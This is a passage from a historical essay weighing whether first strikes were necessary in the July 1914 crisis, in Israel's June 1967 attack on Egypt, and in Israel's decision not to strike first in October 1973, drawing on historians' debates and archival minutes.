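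For some years Russia did wait. Pyotr Stolypin, prime minister until his assassination in 1911, thought that Russia had to avoid war at all costs, and his successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, largely agreed. In November 1912 Kokovtsov blocked military measures that he feared would lead to war. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told him that war was unavoidable and that it would be better for Russia to start it soon. Most of the other ministers sided with Sukhomlinov, and the Tsar dismissed Kokovtsov early in 1914. Yet during the July crisis Sukhomlinov talked tough in meetings while letting the foreign minister know, through informal channels, how weak the army was. Trachtenberg takes this as a sign that, in the political mood of the time, even a worried war minister could not risk sounding cautious.

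Russia's first response was fairly cautious. Pavlov describes how, on 24 July 1914, its ministers proposed that the great powers examine the dispute together. They advised Serbia not to resist an invasion and to leave its fate to those powers. They also left the Warsaw and Vilna districts, nearest Germany, out of the partial mobilization they were considering. France's President Poincaré thought the advice to Serbia was an "abdication".

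Giving way entirely would have harmed Russia in ways that a bigger army in 1917 might not have repaired. Russia had already backed down in 1909 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and Grey warned the German ambassador in December 1912 that Russia would fight rather than accept a second humiliation. Pavlov thinks that if Serbia had fallen, Russia and its partners would have lost all of the Balkans, with Bulgaria, Romania and perhaps others joining the other side.

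A concession over Serbia also wouldn't have eased German generals' fear of the army that Russia would have in 1917, and Russia could not easily prove in 1914 that it would never use that army. Dale Copeland, another contributor to the forum, argues that by late July Russia and France correctly believed Germany was bent on war. If he is right, Germany was fighting a preventive war, while Russia mobilized because it expected an attack within days.

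Trachtenberg replies that French leaders also thought in preventive terms. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, told his government on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion, though he privately thought the army would be readier in a year. On 6 August Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because a peace without victory would leave Germany as strong as before. Poincaré's fear is weaker evidence than it looks, since the war had already begun and he was no longer deciding whether to start one. Schuker adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was mostly confined to soldiers, who had much less power there than in Germany.

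### What leaders knew about mobilization

Trachtenberg's article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) argues that leaders understood what mobilization would lead to and never lost control of events to their generals. If so, the idea of an unwanted war is less convincing. About a week before the war, Bethmann said that if Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. He understood this even though he apparently didn't know about the planned seizure of Liège, which set the most urgent deadline.

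Trachtenberg shows that Fischer misread a remark Bethmann made to the Prussian ministers on 30 July. Bethmann said that Russian mobilization wasn't comparable with mobilization in western Europe and that Russia did not want war. Fischer applied this to general mobilization, which would mean that Bethmann could have kept negotiating and that Russia's order was just an excuse for Germany to attack. But Berlin did not yet know of the general mobilization, so Bethmann was talking about the partial one. He was also repeating what Sazonov had told the German ambassador the day before, and he went on to dispute it.

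If leaders in St Petersburg understood the German position as well as Trachtenberg thinks, their order of 30 July was a decision to accept war, though they may have thought that war was coming anyway. In the same speech Bethmann said that all the governments, including Russia's, and most of the peoples were peaceful but that "control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". This is fair evidence for the view that the war was unwanted. Bethmann had an obvious reason to present himself as swept along, but if he was trying to blame Russia, it was odd to call its government peaceful.

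### Making Russia look like the attacker

German leaders wanted Russia to mobilize first, because a war that looked defensive would unite the German public and might keep Britain out, at least at the start. When Russia mobilized, Müller wrote happily in his diary that the government had managed "to make us appear the attacked". A Bavarian general saw people beaming and shaking hands in the corridors of the war ministry. Geiss called the Russian order a "technical blunder" because it let Germany present the war as defensive.

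Trachtenberg answers with evidence of the opposite mood. On 30 July the Kaiser wrote bitterly that Britain had trapped Germany in a net, and Moltke is said to have wept that night as he predicted a world war. Most of the people who looked happy were not making the decision.

Wanting to shift the blame doesn't prove that a government wants war. A government that expects and dreads war still has reason to want its enemy to look responsible. France pulled its troops back from the border partly for that purpose.

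The German war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary that on the evening of 30 July he and Moltke got Bethmann to agree to decide on preparatory measures by noon the next day. Firm news of the Russian general mobilization arrived shortly before that deadline. Copeland and Schuker think Germany was going ahead anyway and had delayed largely to put the blame on others. But rumours of the Russian order were already reaching Berlin when Bethmann agreed to the deadline, so he may have been responding to them.

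### The halt in Belgrade

Bethmann's last proposal to Vienna is the best test of whether he wanted a way out. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and decided that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the river border, to guarantee that Serbia kept its promises, and then negotiate. Bethmann passed the idea on that evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, but he told his ambassador in Vienna to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back.

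On the evening of 29 July Bethmann learned that Grey had warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stay out if France was drawn in. Before dawn he sent Vienna much sharper telegrams, urging it to accept mediation and warning that Germany would not let an ally drag it into a world war by ignoring its advice. On the evening of 30 July he pressed Vienna again, then suspended the instruction when the general staff reported on Russian military preparations. Moltke, meanwhile, was urging Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia at once, and Vienna never accepted the proposed halt in Belgrade.

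Historians who stress the mobilization race argue that the German chancellor finally tried to stop the slide to war but ran out of time. Fischer's followers answer that he showed no such urgency until British neutrality was in doubt, and that a peace proposal would also help him blame Russia if it failed. The timing doesn't show what changed his mind, because Russia announced its partial mobilization on 29 July, the same day British neutrality came into doubt, and that could also have frightened him.

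Trachtenberg instead suggests that Bethmann may have been willing to settle and changed course late because he was bargaining hard. In a crisis, each side has a reason to hold out until the danger is greatest, because danger pushes the other side to compromise. Trachtenberg is also astonished by how little thought any of the continental governments gave to the terms of a settlement.

Levy's *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990) seems to me to explain Bethmann's behaviour best, because it distinguishes three kinds of war. In Levy's ranking, German leaders most preferred a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, then a continental war against Russia and France, then a negotiated peace, and last a world war that included Britain. Leaders with those preferences would take large risks while they expected Britain to stay out, and would suddenly want mediation when they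 no longer expected that. Copeland argues that they preferred a continental war to a local one. On that ranking, the late telegrams are harder to read as a sincere attempt at peace.

### Reiter's count of preemptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter tested the race argument against the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. Reiter thinks preemptive wars are rare partly because striking first harms the attacker politically.

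Three out of 67 is less than 5 per cent, so most wars don't begin because a government fears an imminent attack. But a list of wars can't show how dangerous that fear is in a crisis, because it leaves out crises that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If governments seriously feared an imminent attack ten times in those years, the fear led to war 30 per cent of the time. If they feared it 300 times, the rate was 1 per cent. Reiter's figures are compatible with either. Preemptive wars might also be rare partly because governments worked hard to avoid frightening their rivals.

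Reiter's count also depends on how he classified each case. If 1914 was mainly a preventive war, only two of his three preemptive wars remain, and neither was a general war between alliances. His result therefore supports the view that governments rarely stumble into war through fear of a first strike, but it can't help decide what happened in 1914, because he had to classify that war before he could count it.

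### Where the two schools part

Some scholars who stress the mobilization race no longer think that soldiers simply misunderstood modern weapons. Scott Sagan argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that offensive plans followed from alliance commitments, since Germany could not protect Austria-Hungary, or Russia help France, by staying on the defensive. Plans made for sensible reasons could still have made the crisis unstable. Van Evera answers the preventive reading differently. He thinks faith in the offensive made Russia's growth much more frightening than it should have been, because a stronger neighbour is less of a threat when defence is easy.

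The two schools can agree that German leaders feared how strong Russia would be by 1917, took a large risk in July and knew that Russian general mobilization would probably mean war. They disagree about whether, on 30 July, those leaders would have accepted a settlement that left Russia free to keep growing stronger. If they would have, Russia's mobilization order ended a chance of peace, and the race to mobilize matters a great deal. Otherwise, the order affected when the war began and who was blamed for it.

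A full record of what Bethmann, Moltke and Falkenhayn said to one another on 29 and 30 July would come closest to settling this question. It would help most if it showed why Bethmann suspended his last appeal to Vienna and what he would have done at noon on the 31st without news from Russia. For Russia, historians would need to know whether Sazonov and the Tsar already thought war was certain when they agreed on general mobilization. The German record is unlikely to turn up, because an air raid in April 1945 burned much of the Prussian army's archive. Scholars also still argue over whether Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's close adviser, rewrote the July 1914 pages of his diary after the war.

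## Israel's first strike in June 1967: was it necessary?

Israel fired the first shots of the 1967 war on 5 June. It claimed to be responding to a movement by Egyptian air and ground forces, but CIA analysts refuted the claim the same day. The debate since then has been about what would have happened if Israel had waited.

If waiting for an Egyptian attack would have destroyed Israel, the strike was strictly necessary. If Israel would still have won, but with more deaths, the strike was only advantageous, and almost any army can expect to save lives by striking first. If Egypt was never going to attack, the strike did not prevent an attack.

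### The case that Israel had to strike

In *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*, Michael Oren, a historian who later served as Israel's ambassador in Washington, argues from Israeli diplomatic files that the government was desperate to avoid war and struck only after exhausting its diplomatic options. By his account, Israel could tolerate the first moves of the crisis. Nasser used a false Soviet warning as a pretext to move troops into the Sinai, and within three days he had 80,000 men and 600 tanks there. Even after he expelled the UN force, Israeli leaders thought he only wanted to look strong.

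The closing of the Straits of Tiran changed their minds. Nasser had regained what Egypt lost in 1956, and he told his National Assembly that God would help Egypt restore the situation of 1948, the year of Israel's founding. Then the pact of 30 May put Jordan's army under Egyptian command. Israeli commanders also expected a large Iraqi force to take up positions in Jordan within days, opposite the strip of Israel between the West Bank and the sea. That strip is about 15 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

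By Oren's figures, the Arab advantage over Israel ranged from just under two to one in men to just under three to one in aircraft. He counts 465,000 men, nearly 3,000 tanks and 810 aircraft in the Arab armies, and his notes give Israel 250,000 men, 1,300 tanks and 286 aircraft. He overstates the gap when he calls the Arab armies several times the size of Israel's forces. The odds were still frightening for a country with no room to retreat. Egypt could also choose when to attack, while Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long.

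Israel's leaders also feared, though they did not say so publicly, an attack on the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, where Israel was secretly approaching a nuclear weapon. Nasser had threatened in 1960 to wage a preventive war to stop Israel from getting one. Israeli intelligence thought an all-out war for that purpose unlikely, but Avner Cohen shows in *Crossing the Threshold* that Rabin worried for years about an air raid on the reactor alone. Rabin said in 1965 that the reactor had so little legitimacy abroad that if Israel went to war over such a raid, it might face "an ultimatum from the entire world".

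Egyptian MiG-21 fighters flew high over Dimona on 17 May and again on 26 May, and Israeli pilots failed to stop them either time. According to Cohen's account in the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War*, the second flight came while ministers were meeting, and Rabin took Eshkol aside to tell him of an intercepted message about coordination between Egyptian fighters and bombers. Ezer Weizman, the head of operations, thought at least 40 aircraft might attack Dimona, possibly that night. Eshkol went back into the meeting and kept this to himself.

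The nuclear part of the crisis comes closest to a standoff over AI projects, because Egypt was tempted to attack a rival's unfinished weapon. It also makes Israel look less helpless, since in late May Israeli scientists assembled two or three crude nuclear devices, and a few officers drew up a plan to explode one in an empty part of the Sinai if all else failed. Cohen doubts that Israel's leaders seriously considered the plan.

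### How the air plan worked

The Israeli air force's plan, called Moked, was to destroy Egypt's aircraft before they could take off. Motti Hod, the air force's commander, said in 1972 that it had spent sixteen years planning "those first 80 minutes" (Orient XXI, *How the Israeli Generals Prepared The Conquest Long Before 1967*).

Egyptian fighters patrolled from first light until 7 a.m. because their commanders thought an Israeli attack would come out of the rising sun. Hod set the strike for 7:45. The journalist Abraham Rabinovich explains in *‘I have a feeling the war is going to start tomorrow’* that the Egyptian pilots would by then be back at their bases eating breakfast. Their senior commanders, who lived off base and arrived at about eight, would still be in their cars.

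The Israeli aircraft flew at treetop height to stay below Egyptian radar. They bombed the runways first, which trapped the Egyptian planes on the ground, and then returned to destroy them. Rabinovich puts the first wave at 160 aircraft, with only 12 left behind to guard Israel, while Tal puts the first wave at about 200. Counts vary, but most put the day's losses at about 300 Egyptian aircraft and about 20 Israeli. Israel put the Egyptian air force out of action within three hours, and later that day it wrecked the much smaller air forces of Jordan and Syria.

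Israel's plan for a first strike could work only if Egypt didn't know the hour. With even half an hour's warning, Egyptian fighters could have been in the air to meet attackers loaded with bombs, with a dozen aircraft left to defend Israel's cities. Given a few days, Egypt could have dispersed its planes or patrolled for another hour each morning. Egypt already expected a war, and Weizman told ministers on 23 May that Israel had lost the chance of strategic surprise. He still thought the air force could surprise the Egyptians on the day.

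Preserving the chance of a surprise attack made other options harder. On 3 June Meir Amit, the head of Mossad, suggested waiting a week and then sending an Israeli ship through the straits, so that Egypt would have to let it pass or fire first. Allon objected that the Egyptians would see the ship and know that an attack was coming. The same evening Dayan told reporters that it was too late for a spontaneous response to the blockade and that Israel would now try diplomacy, though journalists in Jordanian Jerusalem joked that the right headline was "Israel about to attack".

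Striking first gave Israel a real advantage, which it could have lost at any moment through a leak or an Egyptian first strike. But Israel still had that advantage after waiting two weeks from the closure of the straits. Hod told the cabinet on 2 June that each day of delay could increase Israel's losses, but that his pilots would do their job under any conditions.

### The case that Israel could have waited

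In late May the CIA's *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States* estimated that Israel could win control of the air over the Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first. If Egypt struck first, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half its air force. In either case, the paper estimated, Israel could break through the Egyptian lines within several days while holding off Syria and Jordan.

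On 3 June, in *Who Would Win a War?*, Robert Ginsburgh (1967) of the National Security Council staff passed on a similar forecast that Israel would drive the Egyptians across the Suez Canal in seven to nine days. He thought the air force was more likely to lose a quarter to a third of its strength than a third to a half. According to New Politics, he also believed that Israel worried about delay more for political and diplomatic reasons than for military ones. Johnson had already predicted an Israeli victory, telling Eban on 26 May that if Egypt attacked, "you will whip the hell out of them".

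In Schelling's model, these estimates imply a wide gap between F, the value of striking first, and S, the value of being struck. Half an air force is an enormous loss, but the estimates still put S well above the national destruction that the strict case for necessity requires.

American intelligence officers have been proud of this work. Robarge (2005), in *CIA Analysis of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, counts it among the occasions when the intelligence process "worked almost perfectly", and the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, claims that the joint estimate predicted even the day the war would end. The war was over in six days, so the forecast of seven to nine days to reach the canal was too cautious. More importantly, the war tested only the forecast for an Israeli first strike, so nobody knows how well Israel would have fought after losing half its aircraft on the ground.

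Several Israeli generals later said that their country had not been in danger of destruction. Orient XXI collects statements from 1972 by Weizman, by the former intelligence chief Chaim Herzog and by Haim Bar-Lev, who succeeded Rabin as chief of staff. Matti Peled, the quartermaster in 1967, said the idea that Egypt's troops had threatened Israel's existence was an insult to the army. The decisive victory five years earlier gave these men reason to remember being confident. Before the war, however, Rabin had feared tens of thousands of casualties, and the authorities dug mass graves in a Tel Aviv park. Interior Minister Haim Moshe Shapira told the cabinet on 28 May that he trusted American promises more than the army's ability to break the Egyptians.

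The best-known admission that Israel had a choice came from Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet on the eve of the war. As prime minister in 1982, he said that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and added, "We decided to attack him." Begin was defending his own invasion of Lebanon, and in the same speech he described the 1967 war as self-defence. His words are good evidence that he thought Israel could have held back, but he did not think it was wrong to strike.

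Nasser also behaved as if he expected to gain without attacking. New Politics notes that his forces had orders on 5 June to stay on the defensive and absorb an Israeli blow. He had promised the UN secretary-general, U Thant, that he would not start the fighting, and Egyptian participants recall him telling his commanders the same on 2 June. Eban found the promise convincing and wrote that Nasser wanted "victory without war". Egypt's vice-president was due in Washington for talks on 7 June, two days after the strike.

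Oren's side can accept most of this and still reply that a bloodless Egyptian victory would have been dangerous. Nasser would have kept the straits closed and his army in the Sinai, and he could have changed his mind about attacking at any time. This is a serious argument for doing something, but it doesn't show that Israel had to act on 5 June, before the talks.

### The Egyptian attack planned for 27 May

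Some evidence suggests that Nasser came close to attacking. According to Egyptian memoirs and interviews, including the recollections of General Muhammad Fawzi, the army's chief of staff, Egypt prepared an attack for the morning of 27 May and called it off a few hours beforehand. Historians disagree about what the attack was. Oren calls it Asad and describes a large operation against the port of Eilat and other targets in the Negev. Cohen describes an air attack on Israeli air bases and probably Dimona. Other writers call the planned attack Operation Dawn.

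Oren credits the Soviet Union with stopping the planned Egyptian attack. Israel warned Washington that Egypt was about to attack, Johnson passed the warning to Moscow, and the Soviet ambassador visited Nasser at three in the morning to object. Cohen gives some of the credit to a blunt American message to Nasser on 26 May. New Politics doubts there was much to stop. The Americans had told Egypt about Israel's warning before the ambassador's visit, so Nasser learned little from him. One Egyptian official remembered that Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, the head of the armed forces, was upset that the plans had leaked, and that Nasser responded by asking whether Amer thought Egypt was going to start the war. On that evidence, Amer may have prepared an attack that Nasser never approved.

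It is also unclear what Israel knew. On 25 May Eshkol's government sent Eban, who had just landed in the United States, urgent telegrams saying that an Egyptian attack could be imminent. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Johnson that American intelligence did not confirm this. The two governments also disagreed about the number of Egyptian troops in the Sinai, which Israel put at 100,000 and the Americans at half that, according to History News Network. The CIA suspected a ploy to win American support.

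Their suspicion had some basis. New Politics, drawing on the historian Tom Segev, reports that when Israeli officials discussed what to tell Washington, Eshkol suggested they had "better say there is a danger of an attack on Israel". He wrote "All to create an alibi" on a copy of one telegram. Cohen finds it still unclear which piece of intelligence set off the alarm, and both Rabin and the intelligence chief, Aharon Yariv, later distanced themselves from it. Israel may have exaggerated its evidence and been roughly right by luck. The intercepted message that worried Rabin came only the next day.

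Israel attacked nine days after 27 May, so its strike did not preempt whatever Egypt had planned for that day. The episode matters more as evidence about p, the chance that Egypt would strike. If Nasser ordered an attack and cancelled it only under pressure from both superpowers, Israel had reason to put p fairly high even after hearing his promises. If Amer was acting on his own, the danger was of a different kind, and Nasser's promises meant less than Eban thought.

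### The cabinet's decision

The cabinet met through the night of 27 May and divided evenly over whether to attack at once. According to the Israel State Archives summary of the meeting, ministers saw war as increasingly inevitable but could not agree on a plan. The next day messages arrived from Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warning Israel not to strike first, and the government agreed to wait up to three weeks.

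The cabinet waited one week. Jordan's pact with Egypt, the collapse of an American plan to send an international convoy through the straits, and pressure from the generals moved ministers towards war. On 2 June Dayan, the new defence minister, told Eshkol and Rabin that if the cabinet approved a strike on Sunday 4 June, the air force would carry it out on Monday morning. By then Eshkol believed that the United States would no longer object strongly.

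On 4 June the ministers argued for about seven hours. Yariv reported that Egypt's army was moving from a defensive to an offensive deployment, apparently to seize Eilat. Yaacov Lozowick, a former state archivist, reports in Tablet from the transcripts that every minister now thought war inevitable. Shapira, who had resisted for weeks, gave way. Yisrael Barzilai and Mordechai Bentov, both of the left-wing Mapam party, still wanted to give the great powers a last warning. Rabinovich gives the vote as 12 to 2, which fits Tablet's account. Oren calls it unanimous, perhaps because the two went along with the majority afterwards.

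### Preemptive, preventive or an answer to the blockade

The cabinet authorized the army both to "liberate Israel from the current siege" and to "preempt the impending attack" by the Arab armies.

The blockade is the weaker explanation for the attack Israel launched. Dayan dismissed as irrelevant plans to take the guns overlooking the straits, and he left the straits for later. The trade at stake was also small. New Politics counts 117 Israeli-flagged ships at Eilat in ten years and none in almost two years before the crisis, although most of Israel's oil from Iran came that way in other ships. The State Department's legal adviser doubted that closing the straits counted as an armed attack, and thought even an attack on Israeli shipping there would not justify all-out war. The blockade did matter to Dayan as evidence that Nasser was no longer afraid of Israel.

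The evidence is mixed on whether ministers believed an attack was imminent, and so on whether the strike was preemptive. New Politics reports that Yariv told the cabinet on 4 June of Egyptian orders for an assault before the next day. It argues that nobody believed him, because nobody asked to bring Israel's attack forward. This is a weak argument, since Israel was already due to strike the next morning and could hardly have gone much sooner. Stronger evidence of doubt is that several ministers, including Begin, suggested a postponement, which people don't usually do when they expect an attack within hours.

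Dayan and the generals argued mostly that Israel's military position was getting worse. In Rabin's account of a conversation on 1 June, Dayan wanted to attack before Egypt finished fortifying the Sinai, because foreign governments would probably stop the fighting after three or four days. Yariv told ministers that the Arab armies were digging in and acquiring arms, while Israel could get no more. On 3 June the CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) described a rapidly growing belief in Israel that, to avoid eventual defeat, it must either strike very soon or get iron-clad guarantees from the West.

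This is the logic of preventive war, though over weeks rather than years. Most of those who decided on the strike therefore seem to have had preventive motives, along with a real fear of imminent attack. RAND and Reiter both class the strike as preemptive, but if 1914 and 1967 were both mainly preventive, the only case left on Reiter's list of preemptive wars is China's entry into the Korean War.

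Egypt's military and political records, which were still unavailable when Cohen wrote in 2017, could change this picture. They might contain an order for 27 May that Nasser had approved, or show that Amer acted without his approval. A target list would settle whether Egypt meant to bomb Dimona. Orders from the first days of June would show whether the army was preparing to seize Eilat, as Yariv told the cabinet, or waiting to be attacked. Even complete records would not show how Israel would have fared if Egypt had struck first, and the strict case for necessity depends on that.

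## Israel's decision not to strike first in October 1973

Israel's ministers spent two weeks in 1967 guessing whether Egypt would attack, but on the morning of the 1973 war Golda Meir had a detailed account of the enemy's plan. It came from Mossad chief Zvi Zamir, who had heard it from Ashraf Marwan in London the night before. The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* contains a full translation.

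Marwan said that nearly the whole Egyptian army now stood along the Suez Canal. It would cross on several bridges under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and take a strip about 10 kilometres deep before deciding whether to go further. Syria would attack the Golan Heights at the same moment, though he doubted the Syrians would be on time. Israel could check some of what he said. For example, Egypt was moving its airliners out of danger, and on 5 October planes had left London and Munich for Libya without their passengers. Marwan also thought Israel might stop the attack by broadcasting what it knew, and Zamir suggested giving the story to the news agencies.

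Marwan said only that the attack would come "towards evening". Israeli officials took this to mean 18:00, while Elazar, the chief of staff, used 17:00 as his example when he asked for an air strike. The sirens sounded at 14:00, while Meir was telling ministers at the noon cabinet meeting that the attack might come at 16:00.

### The meeting at 08:05

Much of the meeting was about how many men to call up. According to the minutes quoted by Ynetnews, Dayan, the defence minister, proposed 50,000 to 60,000, with more to follow that night if necessary. This would be enough for the air force's reserves and an armoured division on each front. Elazar wanted 200,000, roughly every reservist Israel had.

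Dayan objected on political grounds that the world would call Israel the aggressor if it called up all its reserves before anybody had fired a shot. Elazar thought that calling up 70,000 or 200,000 reservists would look much the same abroad, and that the larger call-up might even show the Arabs they had lost the advantage of surprise. He preferred to be accused of starting the war and win it, since "they'll say it anyway."

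The strike Elazar described would have hit only Syria. At noon Israeli aircraft would destroy the Syrian air force, then attack the anti-aircraft missiles so that they could bomb the Syrian army freely when it advanced. Elazar didn't ask for an immediate decision. He said Israel still had four hours to talk to the Americans, who might confirm by noon that an attack was certain. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still wasn't sure there would be a war. He thought the Egyptians knew they would lose and that Sadat might back down at the last minute.

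Dayan ruled out striking first, even by five minutes, but he wanted to be free to hit Syria as soon as Egypt opened fire. At noon the cabinet was still arguing about what to do if only Egypt attacked.

Meir at first favoured a gradual call-up but came round to Elazar's view, saying her only concern was to be in the best possible position if war came. Dayan then summed up that Elazar should call up the entire reserve. Meir sided with Dayan against striking first. She said a strike was very tempting, "but this is not 1967", and other countries wouldn't believe Israel this time.

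### Meir's reasons

Kissinger had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin and Simcha Dinitz, that Israel must never give anyone grounds to accuse it of starting a war, because such an accusation would make American aid very awkward. According to the Israel State Archives, this advice guided Meir on 6 October. She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days.

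Meir also remembered 1956, when Israel went to war without American consent. As foreign minister, she had led the diplomatic struggle that ended in Israel's reluctant withdrawal from the Sinai. According to Tsoref, in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, she was determined not to repeat the experience.

Waiting seemed an acceptable risk to Golda Meir because her generals had assured her for years that they could hold off the Arab armies in any situation. On the afternoon of October 7, when the Egyptians had crossed the canal in strength, she told Dayan she had thought the army would destroy them as soon as they crossed, and asked what had happened.

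Meir also worried that the warning might be wrong. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Considered ‘Pre-emptive Strike’ against Egypt, Syria Hours before October Attack* quotes her as saying that if Egypt and Syria did not mean to fight, a strike would cause deaths and injuries "for nothing". Zeira's doubts gave her some reason to think they might not, but given the odds Marwan gave for war, this can't have weighed as much as the American reaction.

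At 10:15 Meir saw the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating. She told him that Israel would not start the war but had no doubt of winning it, and that Washington should tell the Egyptians and the Soviets that Israel knew of the planned attack and would not strike first. Keating seems to have found this hard to believe, because towards the end he asked again whether Israel would strike first. "Absolutely no," she said, though she added that it would make things much easier. She also said that Israel had called up some reserves but was avoiding full mobilization. If Ynetnews reports Dayan's summing-up correctly, this understated what she had just approved.

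By the time the cabinet met at noon, Prime Minister Golda Meir had already promised the United States that Israel would not strike first. Justice Minister Yaakov Shimshon Shapira later protested that she had made such a fateful promise without telling the ministers.

### How much Kissinger's advice mattered

On 23 October, with the war nearly over, Kissinger told his senior staff that it was "total nonsense" to say the United States had prevented an Israeli strike. He said Washington hadn't expected a war and so had no reason to advise against a strike. *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom) shows that his account is untrue of the last hours before the attack. In *Report to the President* (1973), Kissinger told Nixon on 6 October that he had warned the Israeli embassy "there must be no preemptive strike". Meir told her ministers that an "order" had come from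 the Americans.

But Kissinger's warning of 6 October against striking first came too late to have caused Meir's decision. He learned of the coming attack at six in the morning in New York, which was noon in Israel and the hour Elazar had proposed for the strike. Meir had made her promise to Keating nearly two hours before. Kissinger's earlier advice is more likely to have influenced her, and the denial of 23 October did not address it.

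Historians disagree about how binding that advice was. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, argues that holding back was a political dictate, imposed on the Israeli army long before October, and that it covered the call-up of reserves as well as a first strike. Tsoref, in a book with Meir Baumfeld that Shalom cites, rejects the claim that the two governments had an understanding about holding back. The minutes fit strong advice better than a firm commitment. Although Dayan talked as if the matter were closed, Elazar would hardly have proposed using the next four hours to sound out the Americans if everyone in the room had known that it was.

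### The American airlift

American military aircraft began landing in Israel with weapons and ammunition on 14 October. Over 33 days they flew 566 missions and delivered 22,395 tons, according to the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. Defenders of Meir's decision credit it with securing the airlift.

Israeli leaders began claiming credit for their restraint almost at once. In a telegram for Kissinger, sent at 01:30 on the first night, Deputy Prime Minister Allon pointed out that Israel had not struck first "for political reasons which he is aware of". On 7 October Meir told the cabinet that Kissinger understood and appreciated what Israel had done. When she met Nixon on 1 November, she said that both Dayan and Elazar had wanted a strike and that she had overruled them. The minutes show Dayan firmly against it, so she was exaggerating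 how alone she had been in opposing a strike, presumably because she thought her restraint would count in Israel's favour in Washington.

The reaction of James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary and one of the men who controlled the weapons, suggests that it was. On the morning of the attack he said that if Israel hadn't started this war, it was "the first time in 20 years", and he wondered aloud whether the Israeli story was a cover. Egypt was claiming that Israel had attacked first, from the sea near Suez. Elazar had been right that people would accuse Israel whatever it did, but the accusation was false and didn't last. By that evening Schlesinger's briefers had told him that Egypt and Syria had begun the war. If Israeli aircraft had bombed Syria at noon, his suspicion would have been correct.

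The timing of the airlift is harder to explain as a reward for Israel's restraint. Israel held back on 6 October, but for the first week Washington sent only what Israel's own airline could collect with its eight passenger jets. Schlesinger thought Israel was exaggerating its needs and feared that open support would anger the Arab states. Kissinger wanted to give enough help, in secret, to have influence over Israel later, and he opposed using American military aircraft. On 9 October Dinitz told him that Israel had lost 49 aircraft and about 500 tanks. Nixon agreed to replace them, but even then no large shipments moved.

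On 10 October, Washington discovered that the Soviet Union had begun a massive airlift to Egypt and Syria. By 13 October, American charter airlines had refused to fly weapons into a war zone, and Nixon, tired of half-measures, had ordered the military to fly them instead. He said the United States would be blamed "just as much for three planes as for 300". Kissinger then told the Pentagon to exceed the Soviet airlift by 25 per cent.

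None of these reasons depended on who had fired first. Even if Israel had started the war, Nixon would not have wanted Soviet weapons to defeat American ones. In the OSD Historical Office's account, Kissinger and Schlesinger quarreled about secrecy, Arab anger and the shortage of aircraft, with no sign that either man felt he owed Israel for its restraint. That restraint probably removed an objection to the airlift but did not motivate it. We can only guess how serious the objection would have been, but an administration already so reluctant might easily have used it to delay for another week.

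The greater benefit of not striking first may have been diplomatic. Israel wanted no ceasefire until it had driven the attackers back, and the United States helped it delay one. The Security Council did not pass a ceasefire resolution until 22 October, when Israeli troops were already across the Suez Canal. Kissinger at first wanted a quick ceasefire to protect relations with Moscow, but according to Tsoref he moved towards Israel's position as the fighting went on and the Soviets made clear that they would not intervene. Gratitude for Israel's restraint was therefore not the only reason for American help, but the United States would have found it harder to stall the Council on behalf of a government that had started the war.

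### What a strike could have hit

Critics of the decision rely on Elazar's claim that a strike would save many lives. They can also quote Meir, who said on 7 October, the worst day of the war for Israel, that if the situation ever came again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start." She made this judgment when she could see the harm done by waiting but could only imagine the harm a first strike would have done.

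Elazar's timetable has a problem. Ynetnews and Shalom both quote him as saying that the air force would need another 30 hours after noon to destroy the Syrian missiles, which would have taken it to 18:00 on Sunday, a day after the expected attack. Yet he went on to say that if the Syrians attacked at five on Saturday, Israeli aircraft would be able to act freely against their army. He may have meant free from Syrian fighters, or the figure may be a slip, since three hours would fit. If 30 is right, many of the missiles would still have been working on the first night, when Israel most needed its aircraft over the Golan.

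The missiles were a serious obstacle. Both Arab armies had large numbers of the Soviet SA-6, a mobile missile that could shoot down both aircraft types that made up most of Israel's ground-attack force. In 1973 the United States had no effective countermeasure to it. The launchers were hard to find because they could move, and cloud would have made them harder to attack, since pilots mostly had to see a battery to bomb it.

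An Israeli strike at noon would also not have repeated the surprise of June 1967. Syrian forces were two hours from launching their own attack, so their missile crews were presumably alert. Because that attack came at 14:00 rather than 17:00 or 18:00, it might have caught many Israeli aircraft on the ground, refuelling after the strike.

The closest test of Elazar's proposed strike came on October 7, when the Israeli air force attacked Egyptian airfields and the troops crossing the canal. Egypt had learned from 1967 and kept its aircraft in concrete shelters. The Israelis suffered very heavy losses and did little damage. This isn't a fair measure of how a strike on Syria at noon on the 6th would have gone, since both Arab armies were fully at war by the 7th, but it suggests that Elazar was too optimistic.

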